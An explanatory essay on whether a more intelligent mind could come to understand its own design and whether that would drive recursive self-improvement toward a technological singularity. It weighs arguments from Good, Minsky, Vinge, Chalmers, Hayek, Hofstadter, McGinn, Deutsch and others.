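# Whether greater intelligence would let a mind know itself, and whether that would bring a technological singularity

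## What intelligence, self-knowledge and the singularity mean, and the argument that joins them

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect that a machine will one day be intelligent enough to understand how its own mind works. It could then redesign itself to be more intelligent, and the redesigned machine could do the same. If this continued, machines would become far more intelligent than people, who could neither predict nor understand what happened next. Other writers doubt parts of this argument. Some think that a mind becomes harder to understand as it becomes more intelligent, so it would never be intelligent enough to understand itself. Others think that machines could become far more intelligent than people without ever understanding themselves.

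The two sides often use the same words for different things. "Self-knowledge" can mean that a person can tell when she is angry, or that she could explain how her brain produces anger. Only the explanation would be much use to someone who wanted to build a better brain.

### Intelligence

In this debate, intelligence means the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many kinds of tasks. The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on machine design being one of those tasks.

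Researchers disagree about whether any single ability should be called intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, notes that many accept a general factor behind people's performance on different mental tasks, while others regard it as a statistical artefact or doubt that it carries over to machines. He also shows that the case for an intelligence explosion can be made without settling this dispute. It can start from any ability that can be used to increase itself, such as skill at programming, provided that a more skilled programmer can write a program more skilled than itself. Other abilities that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, would then rise too if they correlate with programming skill, but whether each of them does is an open question.

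In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished a faster mind from a better one. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would produce any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. He called a sped-up mind of human quality "weakly" superhuman, and kept "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is better in kind.

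### Four kinds of self-knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) defines "self-knowledge", as philosophers usually use the term, as knowledge of one's own mental states, such as what one feels or believes. That sense is too narrow for questions about minds that redesign themselves. In a wider sense, self-knowledge is any true, well-grounded belief about oneself, and four kinds come up in the debate.

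Introspection is knowing one's own current mental or internal states by some route that outside observers lack. A woman who notices that she is angry is introspecting. She would not be introspecting if she found out by seeing her face in a mirror, because anyone else in the room could have learned it the same way. A language model (the kind of program behind AI chatbots) would introspect if it could report which answer it was leaning towards before it had written a word, and that report came from the internal state. A guess based on the text of the conversation would not count, since a reader could make the same guess.

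Even people can introspect only some of their mental processes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), philosophers generally agree that nobody can introspect the early stages of vision or the process that picks out the sounds of speech. People can also be unaware of what causes their choices. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that the position of stockings on display influenced which pair shoppers chose. The shoppers did not mention position, and they denied its influence when the researchers suggested it. Wilson later limited the conclusion to choices with unconscious causes, so the study does not show that people are wrong about what they currently feel or think.

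Knowledge of one's abilities is knowing what one can and cannot do. A student has it if she can tell before an examination which questions she would get wrong. A translation program has it if it marks some sentences as 90 per cent likely to be correct and others as 40 per cent likely, and about 90 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second are correct. Calibration is the match between how confident a mind is and how often it is right. A mind can gain this knowledge without introspection, from a record of its past successes and failures.

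Knowledge of one's design, or self-understanding, is knowing the principles by which one's mind works, well enough to change them on purpose. People have a little of it. For example, a student uses it when she spreads her practice over several days because she knows this makes memories last longer. An AI system would have much more if it could work out which feature of its training made it poor at long calculations and specify a change that would fix the fault.

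Complete self-description is a full account of one's own structure and state, sufficient to predict everything one will do. A person would need a record of every nerve cell and connection in her brain, and a way to calculate her next sentence from it. A machine would need a record of its whole program and the contents of its memory, and a way to work out every later step from them, given any input from outside.

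A mind can have one of these without the others. A chess master may know her strength almost exactly, because her rating is based on hundreds of games against rated opponents, yet know nothing about how her neurons produce her moves. She may not even know how she judges a position. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, points to expert players who feel that they simply see how strong a move is. On her account, they are applying a lot of theory without noticing it.

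A mind can also learn about its own design without introspection, which favours machines. A neuroscientist cannot introspect the early stages of her vision, but she can study how they work by experimenting on brains, including some much like her own. An AI system could likewise read the papers in which its engineers described it. Weak introspection is therefore not in itself an obstacle to self-understanding.

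A complete description does not amount to understanding either. Chalmers considers brain emulation, which means copying a brain into a computer closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He observes that, past a certain point, a more faithful copy is not more intelligent. Somebody who owned such a copy could run it without knowing which of its billions of connections to alter, though Chalmers thinks that experiments on it might well teach her. Conversely, a mechanic can understand an engine well enough to improve it without knowing where each molecule of fuel is.

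### Good's argument, Minsky's remark and Vinge's singularity

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument for an intelligence explosion its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

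The argument still has to show that a machine that designs better than people do can design something better than itself. Chalmers supposes that people designed the first machine more intelligent than they are. Because that machine is a better designer than any person, it can produce a machine more intelligent than any that people can produce. People produced the first machine, so it can produce one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the next machine, as long as each rise in intelligence brings a matching rise in the ability to design.

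Good put human self-understanding at the start of this process. He wrote that people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both to design an ultraintelligent machine. He did not require that machine to examine its own workings before designing another, and he declined to guess what principles the later machines would use.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, did require this. In a passage from 1966, part of which appears in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, he wrote that a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems, and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one, before it could improve itself substantially. Given a model of its own workings, it could treat self-improvement as another problem to solve. Minsky expected programs that could do this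 to evolve rapidly, improving both themselves and their models of themselves. He thought that the phenomena people call consciousness, intuition and intelligence would begin to appear along the way.

Minsky describes a self-model, a representation of a system inside that system. Self-models are usually simplified, so having one is a much more modest achievement than having a complete self-description. Minsky conceded that the programs of his day could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, but he considered this a shortcoming of those programs and saw no inherent reason why a machine could not overcome it.

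The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge himself used the term in 1983, and in his 1993 paper he tied it to the creation of minds more intelligent than human ones. He defined the singularity as a point at which "our models must be discarded", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could result from intelligent computers, computer networks becoming intelligent as a whole, people joining their minds closely to machines, or biologists improving the brain.

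Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, it is technological change that accelerates until nobody can predict its consequences. In the middle sense, which he adopts, it is Good's intelligence explosion. In the strictest sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Suppose that AI systems of human ability need two years to double the speed of computers, and that they run on the computers they improve. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that six months. The total time, 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... years, never exceeds four years however many doublings it includes, so speed would grow without limit within four years. Chalmers points out that physical limits would stop the doubling well before speed became infinite. The example also covers only speed, and the systems in it need to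 know about computer chips rather than about their own minds.

In recursive self-improvement, a system improves itself or its successor, including the ability to make further improvements. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in intelligence caused by machines designing more intelligent machines. The technological singularity is the hypothesised period of change, usually attributed to an intelligence explosion, beyond which people could not foresee or follow events.

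Recursive self-improvement can continue without an intelligence explosion. Chalmers mentions the possibility that a gain of 10 per cent leads to a gain of 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Such a system would improve forever but never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than it was at the start. A singularity in the loose sense could also happen without an explosion, if ordinary progress became too fast to follow. Vinge read von Neumann as describing this kind of singularity.

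### The argument from self-understanding to an explosion

Good's designing machines and Minsky's self-model combine into an argument with four premises.

1. A mind that becomes intelligent enough comes to know its own design.
2. A mind that knows its own design can improve that design deliberately.
3. The improvement makes the mind, or its successor, more intelligent.
4. The cycle repeats, and the gains do not fade.

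If all four are true, an intelligence explosion follows. If it is also true that the explosion would leave people unable to foresee or keep up with events, a singularity follows too.

Premise 1 is about knowledge of one's own design. Evidence that intelligent people are good at reporting their feelings or judging how well they did on a test is only indirectly relevant to it, because that evidence is about introspection and knowledge of one's abilities.

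Premise 2 starts from knowledge of one's design, but Minsky's second condition shows that more is needed. To tell whether a change to itself helped, a mind has to know its abilities before and after. It also needs the means to make the change. A surgeon who understood her own brain perfectly would still have trouble rewiring it, whereas a program can edit a copy of itself.

Premise 3 doesn't require self-knowledge. Whether a given change raises intelligence is a fact about the change, and a mind might well improve its design in ways that only make it faster or cheaper to run. Premise 4 depends partly on the returns to intelligence, meaning how much a given rise in intelligence speeds up the search for the next rise. It also requires self-knowledge, which people tend to overlook, because the improved mind has a new design that it must understand too.

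Some of the best-known arguments against self-knowledge target complete self-description, which none of the premises requires. A proof that no mind can predict everything it will do would not refute premise 1 unless someone also showed that a mind needs such a prediction to improve its design.

There are two main ways to reject the argument. One is to hold that self-understanding stays out of reach as minds become more intelligent. Suppose, for simplicity, that one scale can measure both the complexity of a design and the complexity a mind can understand. Let c(I) be the complexity of a mind with intelligence I, and u(I) the greatest complexity that mind can understand. Premise 1 requires u(I) to reach c(I) at some level of intelligence, and premise 4 requires u(I) to be at least c(I) at every later level. On this view, c(I) is greater than u(I) at every level. The programs that Minsky described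 in 1966 were in that position, since they could improve only what was much simpler than themselves.

The other way is to hold that an explosion does not depend on self-understanding. Loosemore and Goertzel, in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, call a machine's understanding of its own design an "absolute prerequisite" for an explosion. The futurist Peter Bishop replied that people do not understand their own design today and may build an intelligent machine before they do, in which case the machine would not need to understand itself to build the next one either. Vinge had earlier thought that building on the human mind should be easier than first working out what that mind is and then building a machine to match. Chalmers notes that evolution produced human intelligence without forethought, although it took a very long time.

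These two objections affect the argument differently. If self-understanding always recedes, premise 1 is false and the argument fails, but an intelligence explosion might still happen another way. If Bishop is right, the premises could all be true but describe only one of several routes to an explosion. A person can consistently accept both objections, believing that no mind will ever understand itself and that an intelligence explosion is coming anyway.

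## The argument that a mind is always too complex to understand itself

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), the economist Friedrich Hayek tried to prove that no mind can fully explain itself. Other writers have offered looser versions of the argument, including some about minds that become more intelligent. How much these arguments weaken the case for an intelligence explosion depends on how much a mind must explain about itself before it can improve.

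### Hayek's proof

Hayek began with the theory that explaining is a kind of classifying. He thought the brain perceives the world by sorting nerve impulses into classes according to their effects on other impulses. When it sorts many impulses jointly, it forms a model of whatever caused them. A person with such a model can explain an event, because she can tell which parts of the situation produced it and what would have happened if one of them had been different.

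Hayek then argued that anything that classifies must be more complex than the things it classifies. Suppose a machine sorts parcels by ten yes-or-no properties, such as being heavy or fragile. Ten answers fully describe any one parcel for sorting purposes, but the machine must be able to respond differently to each of the 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations of answers. Hayek measured the object's complexity by the number of properties and the classifier's by the number of possible responses, so the classifier is always more complex. He concluded that a mind can fully explain only things less complex than itself, and therefore cannot fully explain itself.

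He compared this to a calculating machine that can't display a number above 999,999,999. There are 500 million pairs of different numbers that add up to 999,999,999, nearly as many that add up to 999,999,998, and so on. The machine can therefore perform more sums than it can count.

Hayek still thought that people could understand how the mind works in general. He called this an "explanation of the principle" and gave the example of clockwork. Someone may know how clockwork turns a pair of hands at constant speeds without being able to build a clock or say exactly where a particular clock's hands will be at a given moment. Hayek offered his own theory of the brain as this kind of explanation. According to *Beyond Complexity* (Cheung, 2011), scholars commonly read Hayek's book as showing why the mind can never fully explain itself and why complex phenomena allow only an explanation of the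 principle.

Hayek also accepted that a more complex brain might explain what happens in a human one, though it could not fully explain itself. He thought it logically possible for people to build a machine that predicted what a human brain would do, because they might need to know only the principles on which the brain works. His proof therefore allows for a series of ever more complex machines, each fully explaining the one before it but not itself.

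Demspey, in *Hayek's Terra Incognita of the Mind*, denies that any machine could predict a mind. He compares minds to the weather, where tiny measurement errors grow until a forecast is worthless. But meteorologists know a great deal about how storms form, even though they cannot predict whether it will rain on a particular day next month. Demspey's objection therefore does not rule out a mind knowing its own design.

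### The race between intelligence and complexity

The idea also circulates as an epigram: "If the human brain were so simple that we could understand it ..." George Edgin Pugh printed it at the head of a chapter of *The Biological Origin of Human Values* (1977). In a footnote, he credited it to his father, Emerson M. Pugh, and dated it to around 1938. O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, found no earlier appearance in print, although writers in 1980 were already attributing it to the biologist Lyall Watson. Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes* identifies the elder Pugh as a physicist.

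Pugh's epigram is about brains simpler than the human one, so it leaves open whether a more complex brain could understand itself. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2006) describes, but does not accept, an argument that it could not. According to this argument, people intelligent enough to understand present human brains would need brains that were correspondingly more complex, so they could never understand their own. Kurzweil raises this argument while discussing the writer Douglas Hofstadter's suggestion that human brains may fall just short of what is needed to understand themselves.

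In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) suggests that a program may need a certain complexity before it can improve itself recursively, and that this complexity may be more than the program can understand. He points out that a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works. He calls this the "Munchausen obstacle", because the program would have to lift itself by its own bootstraps. He adds that the intelligence needed for self-understanding might rise exponentially with complexity, so a system that could analyse itself completely at the start might lose that ability as it improved.

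Whether a mind can come to understand itself by improving depends on which grows faster, its complexity or the complexity it can understand. For example, a mind might have a complexity of 100 and be able to understand anything up to 50. If each improvement adds 10 per cent to its complexity and 20 per cent to what it can understand, it can understand itself after the eighth improvement, when its complexity is 214 and its limit is 215. If the percentages are swapped, the gap widens with each improvement.

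Even in the favourable case, somebody else may have to make the first eight improvements, because a mind that can improve only by understanding itself cannot start improving until it understands itself. This is the Munchausen obstacle, and it matters less if human engineers can make the early improvements.

Neither Kurzweil nor Yampolskiy offers measurements of how fast complexity and self-understanding rise in real minds. The squirrel example does not show which rises faster, because people have more complex brains than squirrels and also understand their own brains far better.

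Greater intelligence might not bring much greater complexity. A common measure of a thing's complexity is the length of the shortest program that would produce it. Yampolskiy reports a proof by Mahoney that, on this measure, the complexity of the nth version of a self-improving program grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Roughly, anyone who had the first version could recreate the nth by running the improvement process that many times, provided that no new information came in from outside. Yampolskiy takes the result to mean that such a program could gain very little knowledge. But the result is also a problem for the view that complexity must outgrow understanding, since complexity in this sense hardly rises. However, someone could be able to recreate a program and still be far from understanding it.

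### Whether an explanation must be as complex as what it explains

Hayek's proof is flawed because he measured the two sides of his comparison in different units. The machine that sorts parcels needs 1,024 possible responses, but ten on-off switches can provide them, because they have 1,024 combinations. If we describe the machine as Hayek described the parcel, by counting yes-or-no facts about its current state, we get ten for the switches plus something for the fixed parts. That may be slightly more than the parcel's ten, but it is far below 1,024. A classifier must be capable of more states than any one object is in, but it doesn't follow that its structure must be far more complex than the object's.

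The calculating machine has a similar problem. It can perform 250,000,000,000,000,000 sums of two different numbers, but its nine-digit display is too short to show that figure. Two such displays side by side could show it, and a person can write it as 2.5 × 10^17.

Part of Hayek's claim still holds. A mind that held a full record of its own current state would have little or no room left to use it, unless that state was regular enough to compress. Yampolskiy similarly points out that a computer system that needs all of its memory to model itself has nowhere to store the result. A program can contain a complete copy of its own code, but the state of a running program includes more than its code.

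But most explanations are not full records. Kurzweil's example is the Mandelbrot set, a mathematical figure that shows new detail at every magnification but comes from a formula six characters long. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbors", which is enough to specify a grid of any size. Someone who knows the rule understands how the grid is put together, even if the grid has more points than she has brain cells.

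### The genome and the wiring of the brain

The size of the human genome gives some reason to think the brain may be regular in this way. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the units of the genetic code. Each can take four forms, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If the strength of each synapse takes four bits to record, the total is 400 trillion bits, or 50 terabytes, which is about 65,000 times the size of the genome.

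This estimate doesn't include which cells the synapses connect. *On human nanoscale synaptome* estimates that identifying one neuron among all the others takes five bytes, so naming a target cell for every synapse would take another 500 terabytes.

The human genome therefore cannot contain a list of the brain's connections. Shuvaev and colleagues contrast this with the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. A table of which neurons connect to which would take about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. For larger brains, the genome must instead contain rules that produce connections as the brain grows.

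Kurzweil used this gap to answer the claim that intelligence never catches up with complexity. He argued that the design of the brain is in the genome, which compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes, so the brain must be much simpler than it looks. His example was the cerebellum, a region involved in skilled movement that contains more than half of the brain's neurons. He said that a few thousand bytes of genetic information describe four types of neuron and how to wire them together. In his account, the growing brain repeats this pattern ten billion times with some random variation, and the child's experience supplies the remaining detail.

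Biologists have objected that a genome specifies very little by itself. In 2010, Kurzweil estimated that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate a brain. The biologist PZ Myers replied in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the genome is the data and the development of the organism is the program. His example was RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids that helps control how cells multiply. Researchers could not work out what it does from its sequence, so they had to run experiments on how it interacts with other proteins. Myers's follow-up, *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), compares Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in a processor and announces how little information it takes to create Microsoft Word.

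*The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) supports part of this objection. It presents the genome as a compressed description of the organism, which the cells of the embryo unpack. The cells have to build new machinery for the unpacking as they go. Someone who read the 775 megabytes without knowing how cells work would be like someone with a compressed file and no program to open it.

A full explanation of the brain would therefore be longer than the genome, since it would also have to cover the chemistry of the fertilised egg and the stages of growth that follow. But it might still be far shorter than a list of synapses. According to *Constructive connectomics*, the genetic information for building the brain's network, including chemical marks on the DNA, can't be much more than the original egg cell can hold.

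Experience adds another sort of information. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) points out that the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop, and that the language areas need exposure to language. Much of an adult's 50 terabytes must come from her own history and from chance. She would need all of it to describe herself completely, but much less to know her design, since a person can understand how memories form without knowing what anybody remembers.

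This distinction helps explain why researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same numbers. *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size”* uses a theorem that a program's output cannot be more complex than the program and its data to infer that the brain is many orders of magnitude less complex than its wiring suggests. *Lost in translation* infers that much of the brain's architecture must differ from person to person, because the genome is too small to specify it. Both could be largely right, since the design that people share may be compact while the details of any one brain are not.

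A compact design can still be hard to understand. Shuvaev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network, a program loosely modelled on connected nerve cells, to recognise handwritten digits. It had about 600,000 adjustable connections and got 98 per cent of new digits right. They then trained a smaller network, with about 2,000 adjustable numbers, to generate connections for the large one. With the generated connections, the large network got 94 per cent right before any further training. A description about 322 times shorter had preserved most of the ability. However, a person could not learn from those 2,000 numbers how the network recognises a seven. Yampolskiy makes a similar point about people, who have access to their own DNA but do not understand how it produces their intelligence.

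Kurzweil's reply therefore gives good reason to doubt that the number of synapses measures how hard the brain is to understand, but it doesn't show that the brain is simple enough for people to understand.

### Understanding shared between minds or stored outside them

Hayek's limit applies to a brain trying to explain itself unaided. A thousand neuroscientists with computers are together more complex than any one of their brains, so even by Hayek's reasoning they might fully explain one.

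*Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, from the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, estimates how much such a group might have to learn. It assumes that half of the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees concerns the brain. That half contains about as much information as 25 million English words, or roughly thirty times the King James Bible. The author thinks that perhaps no single person could understand it all, but that a group of specialists could. The estimate leaves out what human and chimpanzee brains share and the cells that read the genome, so the real task would be larger.

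An AI system might be able to do the same by itself, by making copies of itself and having each copy study a different part of the design. This would work best if the design divided into largely independent parts. Hayek thought that minds do not divide this way, because each mental process gets its character from its relations to all the others. If he was right, a team could understand every part of a mind and still fail to foresee how changing one part would affect the rest. Engineers have the same difficulty with other complicated machines, and they deal with it by testing their changes.

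Yampolskiy argues that storing the understanding elsewhere doesn't solve the problem, because any external memory that a system writes to becomes part of the system. The system then has to model that memory too, and that model needs more memory. This is an obstacle for a mind that wants to predict everything it will do, since what it reads in its notes will affect what it does next. But it's much less of an obstacle for a mind that wants to improve its design. A neuroscientist who fills a notebook with facts about the brain doesn't need a second notebook to explain the first, because her notes haven't changed the principles by which her brain works.

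### Which kinds of self-knowledge the argument affects

The argument is most convincing against the idea that a mind could describe itself completely. A mind that tries to predict everything it will do has to store the prediction, and adding storage also adds to what it has to predict.

Hayek wrote that people can still use their direct knowledge of their own minds to understand mental events and, to some extent, predict them. His argument also does not rule out a mind using its past results to learn about its abilities.

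Knowledge of one's design is the harder case. Hayek thought that explaining a principle and explaining the details differ in degree, and redesign requires something in between. Someone who knows only that a clock contains a weight and gears cannot improve it, but a clockmaker who knows that a longer pendulum makes a clock run slower can correct one that runs fast without working out the position of every gear. Hayek's proof does not rule out a mind understanding itself as well as the clockmaker understands clocks. The argument about growth would rule this out if what a mind can understand always rose more slowly than its complexity, but nobody has shown that it does.

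## Whether self-understanding begins above some level of intelligence

Even if the design of a mind is simple enough for some mind to understand, people may not be intelligent enough to understand it. Self-understanding might begin only above a certain level of intelligence, in which case a mind could reach it by becoming more intelligent. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought this was possible. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued that, for at least one question about the mind, more intelligence would not help. The physicist David Deutsch thinks people already have all the ability they need.

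### Hofstadter's giraffe

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter suggested that human brains might, simply by bad luck, be too weak to understand themselves. He pointed out that a giraffe's brain is very similar to a human one and probably works on the same basic principles, but that a giraffe is nowhere near intelligent enough to discover them. He thought that people might be just below the level needed for self-understanding or already above it, and that a more intelligent being might find the principles perfectly clear.

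This differs from the idea of a race between intelligence and complexity, because Hofstadter assumed that giraffes, people and more intelligent beings all think by the same principles. If we count only the complexity of those principles, c(I) stays level as intelligence rises. A mind will then come to understand itself if u(I), the complexity it can understand, rises to that level. Hofstadter's assumption is plausible for brains that share an evolutionary history, but less so for a mind that redesigns itself, since the new design may use principles that are harder to understand.

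Gödel's theorems, which limit what formal systems of mathematics can prove, are central to Hofstadter's book. According to Nenu (2022), in *Douglas Hofstadter's Gödelian Philosophy of Mind*, many readers wrongly took Hofstadter to be claiming that a version of the theorems applies to minds. Rutgers' *Lecture 6 Quotes* reproduces a passage in which he sees "no Goedelian obstacle" to people eventually understanding their minds. He thought it reasonable to want to know how brains work in general, as people know how car engines work, and contrasted this with trying to understand a single brain in every detail, especially one's own. The general knowledge is about the brain's design, while knowing every detail of one's own brain would be part of a complete self-description.

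Hofstadter sounded more pessimistic in his later book *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), where he wrote that people's nature prevents them from "fully understanding" it. One of his reasons was that a person's idea of herself is shorthand for a huge amount of activity she is unaware of. For example, her body destroys and replaces 400 trillion haemoglobin molecules every second, a number nobody can really take in. His other reason was that people who accept that consciousness results from physical law will still wonder what could make a mere physical pattern be *them*.

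These reasons are compatible with what he wrote about car engines. The haemoglobin example is about details that people cannot perceive in themselves, and the puzzle about physical patterns concerns consciousness rather than how brains solve problems. He made a similar point in 1979, when he imagined a program that monitors itself but cannot follow all of its own processes. It would have some sense of how it works, "without full understanding".

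Physics World's *Going loopy over consciousness*, a review of the later book, omits the word "fully" when it quotes Hofstadter, making his claim look much stronger than it was. The reviewer replies that the claim holds only within Hofstadter's philosophical framework. Even with "fully" restored, the claim doesn't suggest that more intelligence would help, because a more intelligent brain would probably have at least as much going on below its awareness.

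### McGinn's argument that some concepts are out of reach

McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are real and not miraculous.

A mind may be able to recognise a problem even if it cannot grasp the solution. McGinn imagined a mind that could form ideas only by copying what it had perceived, as the philosopher David Hume thought people do. It might wonder why ice melts, but it could never think of atoms, so it would never find out.

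McGinn thought that people are in a similar position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness. His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Some natural property of the brain explains how it produces consciousness.
2. People could discover this property only through introspection or by studying the brain.
3. Introspection acquaints people with their conscious states, but not with how those states depend on the brain.
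4. The senses present the brain as an object in space, and no spatial property could explain consciousness.
5. When people reason from what their senses tell them about the brain, they arrive only at properties that explain physical facts, and these do not explain consciousness either.
6. People therefore cannot discover the property.

In support of step 5, McGinn pointed out that people can get the idea of a molecule by imagining ordinary objects made much smaller. He thought no such extension of what people see in a brain would lead to consciousness. He also argued that people could not have a fully general theory, because it would have to explain how a bat's brain produces its experiences. Understanding that would require knowing what those experiences are like, and McGinn thought people cannot form a concept of them, just as someone born blind cannot form the concept of seeing red.

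McGinn denied that a large increase in general intelligence would solve the mind-body problem. Our descendants could have much bigger frontal lobes and still be unable to solve it, as long as they formed their concepts of the brain and consciousness through perception and introspection. A mind that could think about brains as people think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection, might find the solution easy. But McGinn was unsure whether any possible mind could solve the problem, and said he would not be surprised if none could.

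*Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn's work in the London Review of Books, presents his view as saying that people are either not smart enough or "smart in the wrong way". The reviewer suggests that these may amount to the same thing. But the difference matters to anyone who hopes to reach self-understanding by raising intelligence, because people who are smart in the wrong way could gain any amount of the intelligence they already have and still fail.

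The weakest parts of McGinn's argument are steps 4 and 5. Researchers can record people's brain activity while those people report what they see, and then look for a theory that explains both, so they don't have to reason from physical facts alone. McGinn might reply that they would find only correlations, and that any property they proposed would leave them as baffled as before. But he supports this mainly by inviting readers to imagine a property that would remove the mystery. The fact that they can't do so now is weak evidence that nobody ever will. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, similarly objects that McGinn's thesis is an intuition rather than an argument, and that it relies on a naive view of how knowledge comes from experience.

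History also gives some reason for doubt. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of AI, points out that many scientists once thought physics and chemistry could never explain life. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were coming to accept a "vital principle" beyond physical and chemical forces. Similar claims about other subjects have also held up poorly.

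McGinn's argument is about consciousness, and even if he is right, a mind may not need to explain its consciousness to improve its design. It could find out why it forgets things and fix the fault without knowing why remembering feels like anything. His argument would cast doubt on self-improvement if it also applied to how minds solve problems. McGinn mentions the linguist Noam Chomsky's suggestion that people might never understand the causes of human behaviour either, but McGinn thinks consciousness is mysterious in a different way.

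Problem-solving may be easier to explain. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that roughly the same genes produced brains that could make hand axes and brains that invented nuclear reactors. Evolution did not have to add a separate part of the brain for each invention, which suggests that there are general principles to discover.

### Deutsch's argument that people can understand anything

The astrophysicist Martin Rees speculated that human brains may be unable to understand parts of reality, just as chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory. Deutsch replied in *The Beginning of Infinity*, and the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes the passage at length. Deutsch (2019) gives a shorter version of the argument in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. The summary below combines the two versions.

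1. All thinking is a kind of computation.
2. A universal computer can perform any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
3. The human brain is a universal computer.
4. The human brain can therefore think anything that any other mind can, given enough time and memory.
5. Technology can make up for any lack of speed or memory.
6. People can therefore understand anything that any other mind can.

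Deutsch adds that if people had some inability that no machine could remedy, the world could not be explained. He compares believing this to believing in the supernatural. But McGinn thinks consciousness has an ordinary scientific explanation that people happen to be unable to grasp. The comparison counts against McGinn only if people can understand anything that can be explained, which is the point in dispute.

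Deutsch has a better answer to the examples of chimpanzees and monkeys. He thinks that the ability to understand explanations in general comes in a single jump rather than by degrees, and that people have made the jump while other animals have not. If so, the limits of monkeys tell us nothing about the limits of people. Deutsch therefore believes in a threshold too, but one that is behind us. (His "people" are not only human. In an interview with Nautilus, he said that the word covers more than the humans on Earth, and he expects a truly general AI to be a person as well.)

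The main difficulty is getting from computation to understanding. An ordinary laptop is a universal computer, apart from its limited memory, but Deutsch himself says that computer programs so far have no idea what they are doing or why. To understand something, a computer must also run the right program. Step 6 therefore requires, in addition to step 3, that the human brain run a program that can find and grasp every explanation, which would make people what Deutsch calls "universal explainers".

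Deutsch does not claim to have derived this from the theory of computation. He writes that we have little explanation of how people came to have such abilities, and he only tentatively assumes that they cannot come separately. One commenter on the forum post objected that people cannot wipe and reload their brains, so some fixed feature might always limit what they can think. Another noted that no one could give an example of something no person can think of. People's past success at explaining things is therefore weaker evidence for Deutsch's view than it may seem.

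### More time, more people and more speed

Suppose a woman with unlimited time and paper simulates a brain by hand. If simulating one second of its activity took one calculation for each of its roughly 100 trillion synapses, and she did one calculation per second, she would need about three million years. She would then know what the brain did in that second, even if it was far more intelligent than her own, but she might not understand why the brain did it.

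One commenter on the forum post compared this sort of case to the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone follows written instructions for handling Chinese without understanding the language. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of person and instructions. Deutsch can reply that, besides copying out steps, the woman could guess at the principles behind them and test her guesses, which is how he thinks people gain all their knowledge.

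This should work if she lacks only time and memory, but not if she lacks a concept she cannot form. With unlimited paper, she could write out every possible book of a given length. If McGinn's missing theory can be put into words, one of them would contain it, but she would not recognise it.

A community of researchers can know more than any of its members, but each member must be able to understand some part of the problem. A herd of giraffes, for example, knows no more about the brain than one giraffe does. McGinn compares people trying to explain consciousness to five-year-olds trying to understand the theory of relativity, and adding more five-year-olds would not help.

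Deutsch thinks the members of a community can have all the ability they need and still learn very little. He thinks early humans could think creatively, but for hundreds of thousands of years their cultures suppressed new ideas so effectively that almost nothing changed. Much of this history is conjecture. If it is right, though, humans crossed the only threshold that Deutsch thinks matters, and innovation did not explode until much later.

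A human-like mind running a thousand times faster could do forty years of research in about fifteen days. If it formed concepts as people do, McGinn would expect it to run into the same barrier sooner. It might also fail to cross Hofstadter's threshold, which might require keeping more ideas in mind at once rather than going through them faster. Vinge makes the same point with his example of a sped-up dog. Deutsch would expect that people could eventually understand anything the fast mind could.

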